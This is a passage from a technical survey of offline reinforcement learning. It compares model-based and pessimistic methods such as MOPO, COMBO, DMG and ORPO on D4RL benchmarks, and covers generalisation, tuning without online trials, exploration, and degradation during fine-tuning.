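The second term keeps the model's predictions realistic where data are plentiful, but nothing stops the model from predicting a fall for the unrecorded hard push. According to He, the RAMBO paper argues that COMBO's changes to the critic create local peaks in the value function where a policy can get stuck, and that an adversarial model is less likely to cause this. In the scores listed by Sims and colleagues, however, both methods average less than MOPO (66.8 for COMBO and 67.7 for RAMBO), and RAMBO scores only 56.7 on Walker2d's medium-expert data, compared with MOPO's 112.9.

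MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the ensemble but measures disagreement in the Bellman targets instead of in the predicted states. Suppose an episode ends when Hopper leans more than 30 degrees. Two networks predict a lean of 29 degrees, which the critic values at 20, and two predict 31, which has a value of 0. The predictions differ by only two degrees, but the values have a standard deviation of 10, and MOBILE bases its penalty on that deviation. A two-metre disagreement about how far the robot had travelled would add no penalty if it did not affect future rewards. MOBILE still cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. VIPO applies a related idea earlier, by including inconsistency between value estimates in the training of the model itself.

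The manifold-constrained models of Fang and colleagues stop rollouts at implausible states. They address a different weakness, which is that a network trained to minimise squared error averages over possible outcomes. If a push leads either to an upright landing or to a fall, the network may predict a half-fallen posture that never occurs. An energy-based model can instead assign low energy to both real outcomes and high energy to the posture in between.

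To train the model, Fang and colleagues compress each recorded next state into a short code, alter the code slightly and decode it again. This produces plausible but wrong states, which the model learns to give higher energy than the true next state. Random noise would be too easy to distinguish from real states. However, the wrong examples are all paired with recorded states and actions, so high energy for an unrecorded push depends on generalisation, just as ensemble disagreement does.

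### Choosing λ without trying policies out

Each of these methods has at least one setting that controls how pessimistic it is, and *COMBO* lists choosing its settings offline as an open problem.

The learned model can't be used to choose λ. For any given policy, a larger λ can only lower the penalised return, so the best achievable return in the model is highest at λ = 0. Choosing λ by this score would therefore remove the penalty. A critic's estimates have the same problem, because the least pessimistic critic tends to give the highest ones.

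The right setting also depends on the data. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, tried 12 values of α in TD3+BC. Higher values, which mean less imitation, improved results on poor data but lowered them or made no difference on good data. Datasets outside benchmarks don't come labelled "medium" or "expert", so they propose a score for data quality that requires no trained policy. It uses a critic of the recorded behaviour to measure how much that behaviour differs from random actions. On the D4RL walkers, this score was a better predictor of standard algorithms' performance than the average reward was. It might help in choosing how much to imitate, but it contains no information about a dynamics model's errors, so it cannot be used to set MOPO's λ.

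Another approach is to estimate each finished policy's return from the recorded data and deploy the one with the highest estimate. Jackson and colleagues review several attempts. Paine and colleagues did this without online trials, but tested only cloning and two critic-based methods. Smith and colleagues first calibrate the estimates on policies of known quality, which a new project may not have. Konyushova and colleagues allow a limited number of real trials and use a bandit algorithm to choose which policy to try next. The purely offline estimates still have the original problem, since the data contain little information about a policy that departs from them.

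### Comparisons with equal tuning budgets

Jackson and colleagues argue that most published offline results already depend on real trials, because researchers choose settings by running policies in the simulator and rarely report how often they do so. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting that stays the same across datasets, so that researchers can't in effect use a different method on each task.

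Their test measures how performance depends on the number of episodes used for tuning. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range. They then repeatedly drew eight of the 20 and used a bandit algorithm to choose which one to run in each episode. The result after any number of episodes is the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

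No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC came first at at least one budget on five of them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions and then imitates the better ones, did so on four. In the same test, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO did poorly outside locomotion, partly because of how they train the policy. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model and penalty but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

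More trials did not always lead to a better choice. Some ReBRAC policies for Hopper had a poor average but occasionally scored higher than the reliable ones. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and seven others score 100 in a quarter of their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 55. After one episode each, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the seven has scored 100 and looks best. With only one such policy, the chance would be 25%. Someone who can run only a few trials should therefore compare only a few policies.

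Model-based methods also get help that is rarely mentioned, because most implementations, including those of Jackson and colleagues, copy the rule for ending an episode from the simulator. The model still has to predict the robot's posture, but the algorithm is given the exact rule for which postures count as a fall. Jackson and colleagues call this unrealistic and kept it only to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

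The table shows the average score over the three walkers for each of the ten algorithms that Jackson and colleagues reimplemented. These scores come from a check of the code, not from the test with limited trials. SAC-N is SAC using the lowest value estimate from N critics.

| Algorithm | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Expert | All 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.7 | 54.0 | 28.7 | 73.7 | 103.7 | 52.5 |
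| TD3+BC | 6.9 | 65.1 | 58.1 | 102.7 | 105.9 | 67.8 |
| IQL | 8.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 104.2 | 104.8 | 69.9 |
| ReBRAC | 14.2 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 108.0 | 109.0 | 77.4 |
| CQL | 20.6 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 55.7 | 2.4 | 42.2 |
| SAC-N | 24.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 102.9 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| EDAC | 13.8 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 108.5 | 28.7 | 61.7 |
| MOPO | 22.1 | 66.9 | 55.7 | 72.0 | 40.1 | 51.4 |
| MOReL | 18.0 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 54.0 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
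| COMBO | 21.5 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 41.5 | 47.0 |

On random data, the three model-based methods beat all the methods that imitate recorded actions. On expert data, the model-based methods score between 24 and 42, while simple behavior cloning scores 104. A likely reason is that expert data contain few mistakes for a model to learn from. ReBRAC has the highest average, and its only poor results are on random data.

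Individual scores still depend heavily on implementation and settings. For example, COMBO scores 3.1 on Hopper's medium data here and 97.2 in the list by Sims and colleagues.

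## Generalisation to unseen states and tasks

A D4RL score measures how well a policy performs in the environment that produced its training data. A deployed policy also encounters situations absent from that data. Critics often object that pessimism makes policies worse at handling these situations, but whether it does depends on the kind of generalisation they require.

### Three kinds of generalisation

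Stitching together pieces of recorded trajectories is the least demanding kind of generalisation, because only the combination is new. A behaviour constraint allows it, because each action on the new route was recorded. The constraint can still interfere where two trajectories meet if most of the actions recorded there lead the wrong way, since the cloning term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards their average. An uncertainty penalty hardly affects stitching, because it is small along the whole route. The methods differ more when two trajectories pass close without meeting. BCQ can cross the gap if the necessary action resembles those recorded nearby. MOPO and MOReL treat the gap like the uncertain step in the shortcut example.

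A policy may also have to act well in states that no recorded trajectory contains. It may choose actions that lead there because the critic or model predicts a better route, or a gust of wind or accumulated small errors may push it there. A behaviour constraint gives no guidance in such states. An uncertainty penalty makes the policy choose them less often, and MOPO's rollouts train it in unrecorded states a few steps from the data. MOReL's rollouts provide no training beyond the first unknown state-action pair.

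The most demanding kind is a changed task or environment. If only the reward changes, one can recalculate the recorded rewards and train again. A behaviour constraint then ties the new policy to behaviour meant for the old goal, while an uncertainty penalty lets it depart from that behaviour where the model seems reliable, as MOPO did in halfcheetah-jump. If the environment itself is new, such as an unfamiliar level of a video game, the policy often has to cope without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. The cloning term in TD3+BC and the penalties in MOPO and MOReL operate only during training, so they cannot steer the policy away from anything in the new level. They matter only through the network that they helped to produce. (A change in the physics, such as a heavier leg, calls for robustness to model mismatch, which is a separate problem.)

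### The argument that pessimism prevents generalisation

The objection has three premises:

1. States and actions that are missing from the data are uncertain.
2. A pessimistic algorithm penalises whatever is uncertain.
3. The policy avoids whatever the algorithm penalises.

If all of them held, a pessimistic policy could never benefit from anything new, and a larger penalty would make this worse. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) lists several recent methods that reduce conservatism to generalise better. According to one paper it cites, some conservatism is necessary but should be as mild as possible.

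An ensemble can assign low uncertainty to steps that are missing from the data. Lu and colleagues found that a model can predict steps far from the data well, and that its networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. An ensemble penalty therefore does not discourage some new behaviour, including some that is dangerous.

MOPO and MOReL penalise uncertainty, but not every offline method does. IQL never evaluates an unrecorded action during training, so it has nothing to penalise. TD3+BC penalises distance from the recorded action, even where the critic's value estimates are accurate.

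The link from penalty to avoidance is the weakest in the argument. An equal penalty on every action in an unfamiliar state can change whether a robot goes there, but not what it does if the wind pushes it in. Suppose an unfamiliar state X offers two actions, worth 10 and 8, and the algorithm subtracts 5 from each. The values become 5 and 3, so the policy still picks the better action. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the robot can move to X or to a familiar state worth 7. Without the penalty, moving to X is worth 9 and moving to the familiar state is worth 6.3, so the robot goes to X. With the penalty, moving to X is worth only 4.5, so the robot goes to the familiar state.

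A penalty of 5 on the better action and 1 on the worse one would give penalised values of 5 and 7, so the robot would choose wrongly in X as well. Within a state, only the differences between penalties matter. In a new game level, where every state is unfamiliar and the agent cannot stay away, pessimism affects the agent's choices only through these differences.

### Unrecorded actions close to the data

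Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that one can trust a critic to some extent for actions near the recorded ones. Suppose the data contain a push of strength 0.50 but none of 0.52. When training corrects the value of the recorded push, the value of the unrecorded one changes too. Mao and colleagues prove that, for a smooth critic and a small enough learning rate, this change is close to what training directly on the unrecorded push would produce. The error is proportional to the distance between the pushes.

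Their method, DMG, uses the target

r + γ[λ × (highest Q among nearby actions) + (1 − λ) × (highest Q among recorded actions)]

where a nearby action is one within a distance ε of a recorded action, and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the best recorded action in the next state is worth 5, and the critic wrongly values a nearby action at 9. With λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the mistake raises the target by 0.99 instead of 3.96.

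If the critic generalises correctly to nearby actions, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses only recorded actions. If it doesn't, the overestimate relative to learning from recorded actions alone is still at most

λεKγ / (1 − γ)

where K is the most that the critic's value can change per unit of action. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and K = 10, the limit is about 25 for λ = 0.25 and 99 for λ = 1. Mao and colleagues describe the mixing as lowering the discount factor for such errors from γ to λγ. Their bound implies a weaker effect, because λ reduces an error only when it first enters a target. After that, the error is part of a recorded action's value and passes back at the usual rate.

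They also prove a lower bound on the policy's real return, but the proof assumes that the probability of each next state changes gradually with the action. Strictly speaking, this assumption fails on the benchmark they used. In a deterministic simulator such as Hopper, a slightly different action leads with certainty to a slightly different state, so the probability of any particular next state can jump from 1 to 0.

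On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert walker datasets (v2), DMG averages 89.6 and IQL 76.9. On AntMaze, which requires stitching, DMG averages 73.2 and IQL 65.4. The gains depend on data quality. On Hopper's medium data, DMG scores 100.6 and IQL 66.2, but on its expert data the scores are 111.5 and 109.4. When Mao and colleagues added DMG to SQL, another method that learns only from recorded actions, scores rose on all six medium and medium-replay datasets and fell slightly on all three medium-expert ones.

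Relying too heavily on the critic hurt performance. Value estimates rose with λ and diverged in several runs, and the best results came from moderate settings of both λ and the behaviour constraint. ReBRAC, which Mao and colleagues left out of their comparison, did about as well while penalising every departure from the recorded actions, so loosening the constraint is not the only way to reach such scores.

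The form of a constraint can matter as much as its strength. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared different ways of deriving a policy from the same critic. Weighted cloning imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. DDPG+BC maximises the critic's value plus a cloning term, much like TD3+BC. On a walker task with data from exploratory policies, weighted cloning scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 with the same IQL critic. DDPG+BC was better or about as good in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic.

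Part of the reason is that weighted cloning cannot leave the range of the recorded actions. If the recorded pushes vary from 1 to 3 and the best push is 0, the lowest push it can produce is 1, however accurate the critic is. DDPG+BC can produce pushes below 1 if the critic rates them higher, although the cloning term still pulls it towards the recorded actions.

### Errors in the states that a policy reaches

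DMG allows new actions in recorded states, but its critic never trains on unrecorded states. Park and colleagues examined what policies do in such states. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks (two ant mazes, a kitchen task and three tasks for a robotic hand) and then let it continue training with new experience. Throughout, they measured the squared difference between the policy's action and an expert policy's action in three sets of states:

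- the states in the training data;
- held-out states from the same dataset;
- the states that the policy visited when it ran.

In many of the tasks, further training reduced only the error in visited states. The errors on training and held-out states often did not change at all, even as performance improved. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already be very good at learning what to do in the states that the data cover, and that failures in other states are often the main limit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites their paper and calls this kind of generalisation the main bottleneck for offline methods.

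An error that stays flat can still be high. A policy can also differ from the expert harmlessly when several actions are equally good. The average error in visited states depends on both how well the policy acts in each state and how often it visits that state. Suppose a policy's error is 0.01 in familiar states and 1 in unfamiliar ones, and it spends 20% of its time in unfamiliar states. Its average error is about 0.21. If it learns to spend only 5% of its time there, the average falls to about 0.06, although its actions in unfamiliar states are as bad as before. Pessimism is meant to reduce the time spent in unfamiliar states, so the measurements are not evidence against it. The experiment also tested only IQL, so it cannot show that more pessimistic training causes larger errors.

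One of two remedies Park and colleagues tested was to collect more varied data by adding noise to an expert's actions. In an ant maze and a pen-turning task, performance generally improved as coverage widened, even though the noise made the recorded actions worse.

The other remedy adjusts the policy while it runs. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) replaces each action a with

a + β × (the gradient of Q with respect to a)

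where β sets the size of the step. In the one-state problem used earlier to illustrate the imitation ceiling, the cloning term held the policy at 1, while the best action was 0. The true value is −a², so its gradient at 1 is −2, and with β = 0.25 the action moves to 0.5. A related method, test-time training, updates the policy itself on the states it meets, keeping the critic fixed and penalising large departures from the offline policy.

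Both methods improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. As the one-state example shows, OPEX can also help in familiar states by making the policy imitate the data less closely, so better scores do not prove that it corrects errors in unfamiliar ones. OPEX also relies on the critic's gradient in states where the critic had no training data, and pessimism is meant to limit that kind of reliance.

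### New levels and new instructions

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for offline learning in which the test environments differ from the training ones. One part uses Procgen, a set of two-dimensional video games with automatically generated levels. The other uses WebShop, where an agent follows written instructions on a shopping website. The datasets vary in size and in the skill of the recorded agent. Each contains trajectories from a limited number of levels or instructions, and the trained agent is tested on new ones.

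Offline methods did worse than online reinforcement learning on the new environments. They also struggled to match it on the training environments, so poor generalisation does not explain the whole gap. When the data came from many environments, Mediratta and colleagues found that behavioural cloning did better on new ones than offline reinforcement learning or sequence modelling, which predicts actions from the trajectory so far.

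This result only partly supports the objection to pessimism. Cloning copies the recorded actions as closely as it can, so staying close to the data cannot by itself prevent generalisation. Cloning also beat sequence models, which have no uncertainty penalty. The difficulty is more likely that a value function must predict long-term returns in each new level, whereas cloning does not maximise a value estimate and only needs to identify which action suits the current situation.

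More diverse data improved every offline method's performance in new environments, but more data alone did not. A method trained on a thousand trajectories through one maze mostly learns the layout of that maze, while a method trained on one trajectory through each of a thousand mazes can learn how to get through mazes in general. Coverage, as defined in the guarantees for pessimism, does not capture this difference because it concerns only the states and actions of a single environment.

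Despite cloning's success here, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better when rewards are rare or the data are noisy. On long tasks, offline reinforcement learning with sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data could do better than cloning with expert data. These findings concern how well each method uses its data, which does not guarantee transfer to new levels.

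Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, study how to combine a little data from the new environment with a larger source dataset from elsewhere. In Procgen, they train CQL and IQL on 40,000 source samples and between 1,000 and 4,000 samples from the target levels. This is easier than zero-shot generalisation because some target data is available to check the algorithm's assumptions.

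### Symmetric and lopsided penalties

Weltevrede and colleagues challenge the idea that more pessimism means worse generalisation. They study environments that are symmetric versions of one another. In their main example, a two-jointed arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle has to bring its hand to the centre. The policy trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to work at any other angle. Rotating the whole arrangement does not change the best torques, so the optimal values are the same at every angle.

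To isolate the effect of pessimism, they give a network a list of pessimistic values for the states on the optimal path and train it to reproduce them. Their first theorem concerns values that are the same at all four training angles. If the best action leads the others by a sufficient margin, the network will with high probability choose optimally at every new angle, however far the values lie below the true ones. The proof has four steps:

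1. Take the average output of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks trained on all four angles. By an earlier theorem, this average treats the four rotations exactly alike.
2. At an angle between two training angles, the average can differ from its output at a training angle only by a limited amount. The limit grows with the distance to the nearest training angle and with the size of the training values.
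3. A single network stays within a fixed distance of the average, with a chosen probability.
4. If the best action's lead is more than twice the sum of these two errors, no other action can overtake it.

Suppose the errors are at most 0.3 and 0.1. The best action's value can then be 0.4 too low and another action's value 0.4 too high, so a lead of more than 0.8 is enough to keep the best action ranked first. This step does not depend on the distance from the true values.

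The written proof has a gap. The limit in step 2 depends on the magnitude of the pessimistic values, and Weltevrede and colleagues replace these with the true values on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can have a larger magnitude, as −99 does compared with 1, so the necessary lead may grow with the penalty. If the penalty falls only on the inferior actions, the actual lead grows too, and the conclusion may still hold when the training angles are close enough together, but the proof does not establish it for all penalty sizes.

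Their second theorem states that a lopsided penalty can do more harm than a much larger symmetric one. In the example, an agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, and actions 2 and 3 do nothing, so with γ = 0.9 the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. The table applies a penalty of 1 to actions 2 and 3 at some of the training angles. The last row gives the values at 45 degrees if the network continues the rotating pattern smoothly.

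| Angle | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45° (new) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

Action 1 is best at all four training angles. The values of action 3 are high at 0 and 90 degrees and low at the other two, so a smooth curve through them peaks at 45 degrees, above any value in the training data. At 45 degrees, the agent therefore chooses action 3, which leaves the state unchanged, so it repeats the action forever and gets a return of 0. If the penalty on actions 2 and 3 were 1,000 at every angle, the curves would be flat and the agent would choose correctly.

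The lopsided penalty is mild only by comparison. In this example it must exceed about 0.48 to mislead the agent, and the proof requires a larger penalty to allow for the network's own errors. The proof also repeats the questionable step of replacing pessimistic values with true ones.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on the arm. They limited it to nine combinations of torques and took approximately optimal values from an agent trained online. The symmetric version subtracts the penalty from every action except the best. In the lopsided version, the penalty on two inferior actions varies with the angle, as in the example above. The table gives the average return at 100 new angles over 50 seeds, out of a maximum of about 1.

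| Largest penalty | Symmetric | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism improved generalisation when it was symmetric, because it widened the gap between the best action and the others. An offline algorithm could not identify which action to exempt from the penalty, and subtracting the same amount from every action would leave the gap unchanged. The lowest score, with a lopsided penalty of 10, also reflects a failure to learn the training task, as the return at the training angles fell to 0.51.

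In offline learning, the dataset determines where the penalties are largest. If a walking robot's records contain many left turns and few right turns, an uncertainty penalty will usually be larger for right turns, even though both are equally useful. One remedy is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the data, such as mirror images. Another is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs for an observation and its transformed copy.

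Weltevrede and colleagues compared the two using ten trajectories from a single shoulder position and rotations of 90 degrees. The expert data come from a good policy. In the suboptimal data, that policy acts at random 60% of the time. The mixed data are half expert and half suboptimal. The returns are averages over 20 seeds at new angles.

| Algorithm and data | Neither | Augmented data | Consistency loss |
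|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both remedies help a great deal. The consistency loss has a large advantage for IQL on mixed and suboptimal data, but for CQL it has a clear advantage only on expert data. For IQL, the loss has to apply to the policy. Applying it only to the critic brought no significant improvement, because the policy is a separate network that still trained only on the original observations.

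These experiments are better evidence that symmetry helps than that the amount of pessimism does not matter, because they do not compare different amounts of pessimism within IQL or CQL. Weltevrede and colleagues also chose the settings by running policies at separate validation angles, which an offline learner could not do.

The approach requires someone to know the symmetry in advance. An engineer can supply rotations or mirror images, but no simple transformation turns one Procgen level into another or a light leg into a heavy one. The theory also assumes that the network already acts optimally in the training environments, so it does not address whether a large penalty would stop the algorithm from finding the best policy there. The equivalent for MOPO would be to add mirrored transitions before training the dynamics models. This should make ensemble disagreement more symmetric, but Weltevrede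 and colleagues did not test any model-based methods.

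## Exploration before and after offline training

Better generalisation improves a policy without new data. The other way to improve it is to collect data the dataset lacks, which means visiting the uncertain states that pessimistic training teaches the policy to avoid.

### One estimate, two signs

MOPO trains its policy on the reward r − λu. Agents that explore online often train on r + βu instead, where u is an estimate of uncertainty and β sets the size of the bonus. Jin and colleagues obtained their penalty by flipping the sign of such a bonus. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same parallel between VI-LCB, a pessimistic offline algorithm, and UCB-VI, an optimistic online one. Both have a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality and a sharper version that also accounts for how much the value of the next state varies. If all of an action's outcomes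 are worth about the same, u becomes small after fewer samples in the sharper version. VI-LCB with this sharper penalty needs as little data in the worst case as any offline algorithm can.

R-MAX, the online algorithm mentioned earlier, takes the opposite approach to MOReL. It starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the highest possible reward, and it corrects the model as the agent observes real outcomes (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The agent therefore favors actions it has not tried.

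In the toy version of Hopper, the highest reward is 3 and γ is 0.9. R-MAX would assign the unrecorded hard push at landing a value of 30, as if it earned 3 at every step from then on. Pushing off from the crouch would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 30) = 26.2. The robot would therefore push off, push hard, fall and record a reward of 0. After that it would sit down and take its 3. MOReL assigned the same push a value of −26, so its robot sits down from the start.

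The failed trial lowers R-MAX's return by 1.1, because the robot earns 1.9 in that episode instead of 3. Whether the trial is worth this loss depends on how the agent can use the result. Suppose there is a probability p that the hard push is a leap worth 10, which would make pushing off worth 10 as well, or 7 more than sitting down. A fixed policy has to push hard in every episode or in none, so pushing hard is better on average only if p is above about 14%, however many episodes follow. An agent that keeps learning can try the push once and then stick with the better option, so over 100 episodes the trial raises its expected total return if p is above about 0.16%.

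An agent that will never learn again therefore loses nothing by not exploring, since nothing it discovers can change what it does later. It may still lose reward by avoiding a good action, but that is the ordinary cost of pessimism, as with the two-armed bandit. Avoiding uncertainty has a further cost when someone is still collecting the dataset or when training continues after deployment. (A policy with memory can also learn within a single deployment, which the next section covers.)

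### Exploring before training

Exploration and pessimism can be used in sequence. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent first explores without knowing the reward. Once the reward is known, a pessimistic offline algorithm learns from the data the agent collected.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this order with neural networks. Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

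1. An agent explores a simulated environment for a million steps with no task reward.
2. The researchers choose a task and calculate its reward for every recorded transition.
3. An offline algorithm learns the task from the relabelled data.

The study compared nine exploration methods. One takes random actions. Others reward the agent for reaching transitions that a model predicts badly, for covering many different states, or for developing a varied set of skills. Disagreement rewards the agent for finding transitions on which an ensemble of five models disagrees, so the agent seeks out the kind of transitions that MOReL uses its detector to avoid.

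For the third step, they compared plain TD3, which has no offline safeguard, with behavioural cloning and three offline methods: TD3+BC, CQL and CRR, which clones only the recorded actions its critic rates highly. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah-like robot run and reaching with a robot arm. TD3 usually outperformed all three offline methods. In another test, on a walking robot, it performed best at every dataset size from 100,000 to ten million steps.

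The order reversed on task-specific data, which Yarats and colleagues took from the replay buffer of an agent learning a single task. TD3+BC performed best on these data, but they were of little use for other tasks. TD3's average performance on standing, walking, running and flipping was 106% higher when it learned from exploratory data than when it learned from the data of an agent that had practised only standing.

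Mixing exploratory and task-specific data gave most of the benefit of both. With the dataset fixed at 1,000 episodes, replacing a quarter of the task-specific episodes with exploratory ones let TD3 do nearly as well on new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained only on task-specific data. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning gained much less from mixing. Yarats and colleagues suggest that staying close to a mixture of behaviours hurts performance when most of them were not aimed at the task.

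Exploratory data give an offline agent the corrections that an online agent would get from its own mistakes. If the Hopper dataset contains hard pushes at landing and the falls that follow, the critic should not learn to value those pushes at 4. Pessimism is needed when training can favour actions whose consequences are missing from the data, and wide coverage leaves fewer such actions. An uncertainty penalty should shrink automatically on such data, whereas the cloning term in TD3+BC keeps its full strength. Yarats and colleagues tested no method with a penalty based on model uncertainty, so their results are stronger evidence against fixed behaviour constraints than against pessimism in general.

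The tuning also favoured TD3 on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline methods on task-specific data from the running cheetah and then used the same settings everywhere. TD3+BC would probably have done better on exploratory data with a much weaker cloning term, since it becomes nearly identical to TD3 as that term approaches zero. They suggest future work on an algorithm that adjusts itself to the dataset.

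Too much novelty-seeking can also make the data worse. For the robot arm, random actions produced better data than all eight dedicated exploration methods, which drove the arm out of its workspace into regions with little reward. On the running task, no dataset led to a near-optimal policy, probably because the agent rarely ran fast while exploring.

ExORL moves the danger of trial and error to data collection rather than removing it, because an agent first spends a million steps trying whatever is new. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients. For a machine that can survive some falls, mixing a modest share of exploratory data into the dataset is more realistic.

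### Exploring inside the model

A dynamics model is a place to explore without real falls. MOPO makes limited use of it, because the policy that generates the rollouts is the same one that the penalty discourages from unfamiliar regions. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* introduced ORPO, which trains two policies in the same learned model:

1. A rollout policy learns to maximise r + λₒu, so it seeks actions that are both promising and uncertain.
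2. ORPO replaces the reward in each of its simulated transitions with r − λₚu.
3. An output policy trains on these relabelled transitions, its own rollouts and the recorded data, using TD3+BC.

Only the output policy runs in the real environment, and its penalised reward has the same form as MOPO's. The gain must therefore come from a better search for the policy that maximises that reward.

The shortcut example shows how this can happen. The known path is worth 10, and the shortcut begins with one uncertain step and leads to states worth 30. If the penalty on the uncertain step is 5, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22, which is still more than the known path. But early in training, the critic has no reliable estimate for the states beyond that step. If it values them at 0, its estimate for the shortcut is −5, so the policy stays on the known path and its rollouts never supply the transitions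 that would correct the estimate. A rollout policy with a bonus takes the uncertain step in the model. The critic then learns that the states beyond it are worth 30, and the output policy switches to the shortcut with the penalty still in place.

ORPO's theorem is consistent with this reading. For problems with linear dynamics, it gives MOPO's lower bound minus ε, the gap between the output policy's penalised return and the best possible one. Exploration in the model can reduce ε, but not 2λε_u, the loss due to model error under the comparison policy.

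The table compares ORPO with a rerun of MOPO on D4RL's v2 data and on two versions of the jumping task. The harder version uses trajectories from a random policy and penalises unhealthy postures. The jumping figures are returns, and the D4RL figures are normalised scores.

| Task | MOPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 walker datasets | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 21.1 | 111.0 |
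| Walker2d, medium | 16.8 | 55.5 |
| Hopper, random | 31.7 | 9.2 |
| halfcheetah-jump | 4,412 | 5,218 |
| halfcheetah-jump, harder version | −1,882 | 4,868 |

ORPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was Hopper's random data, perhaps because Hopper's episodes end when it falls, which makes most of the optimistic rollouts useless. However, Hopper's medium-expert data alone account for 45% of the total gain, and Lu and colleagues had already achieved a similar gain on the v0 version by retuning MOPO. The harder jumping task is better evidence, since COMBO, the strongest alternative there, scored only 2,783.

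The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. A negative λₒ penalizes the rollout policy too. The output policy's λₚ was 4.56 on the HalfCheetah data below and 2.48 on the Walker2d data.

| λₒ | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| −1 | 39.1 | 85.5 |
| −0.1 | 40.6 | 91.1 |
| −0.01 | 38.5 | 91.3 |
| 0.01 | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| 0.1 | 41.2 | 88.6 |
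| 1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 26.0 | 0.1 |

Rollouts with a slight penalty (−0.1) worked as well as those with a slight bonus (0.01). It seems to be enough for the rollout policy to be much less pessimistic than the output policy. A large bonus severely hurt performance on Walker2d, presumably because the rollout policy spent its time in regions where the model is useless.

The output policy still needed pessimism. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, a variant that also applied the bonus to the output policy earned higher returns than MOPO in the model, but its real performance deteriorated as the model errors grew, and it finished about level with MOPO. ORPO also takes longer to train, and the paper warns that it may do worse than ordinary penalties in tasks that strictly prohibit unfamiliar actions.

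### Why fine-tuning can make a policy worse

Offline-to-online fine-tuning continues training an offline policy with newly collected experience. Performance often drops at first, even though the new data correct the critic's errors. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls a temporary drop "unlearning" and reserves "forgetting" for damage from which the policy hardly recovers. On a D4RL kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to almost 0% success when fine-tuned on new data alone, and neither recovered.

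One cause is that pessimistic values are too low. Suppose the critic estimates the value of a good gait at 20, when it is really 80. The robot tries a clumsy gait online and gets a return of 40. Once the critic has learned this value, its estimate for the clumsy gait is twice that for the good one, and the policy switches to the clumsy gait. The low estimate did no harm offline because the good gait still had the highest estimated value.

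A sudden change in the data can also drive values down. The policy's own rollouts contain states and actions that the offline data did not, and conservative training has given these low values. Suppose Hopper makes a good hop, earns 1 and lands in a slightly unfamiliar state whose true value is 10 but whose estimated value is −20. With γ = 0.9, the target for the hop is 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17 instead of 10. The hop before it gets a target of 1 + 0.9 × (−17) = −14.3. If training also continues to push down the values of unseen actions, as CQL does, the estimates keep falling. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral", and by the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline.

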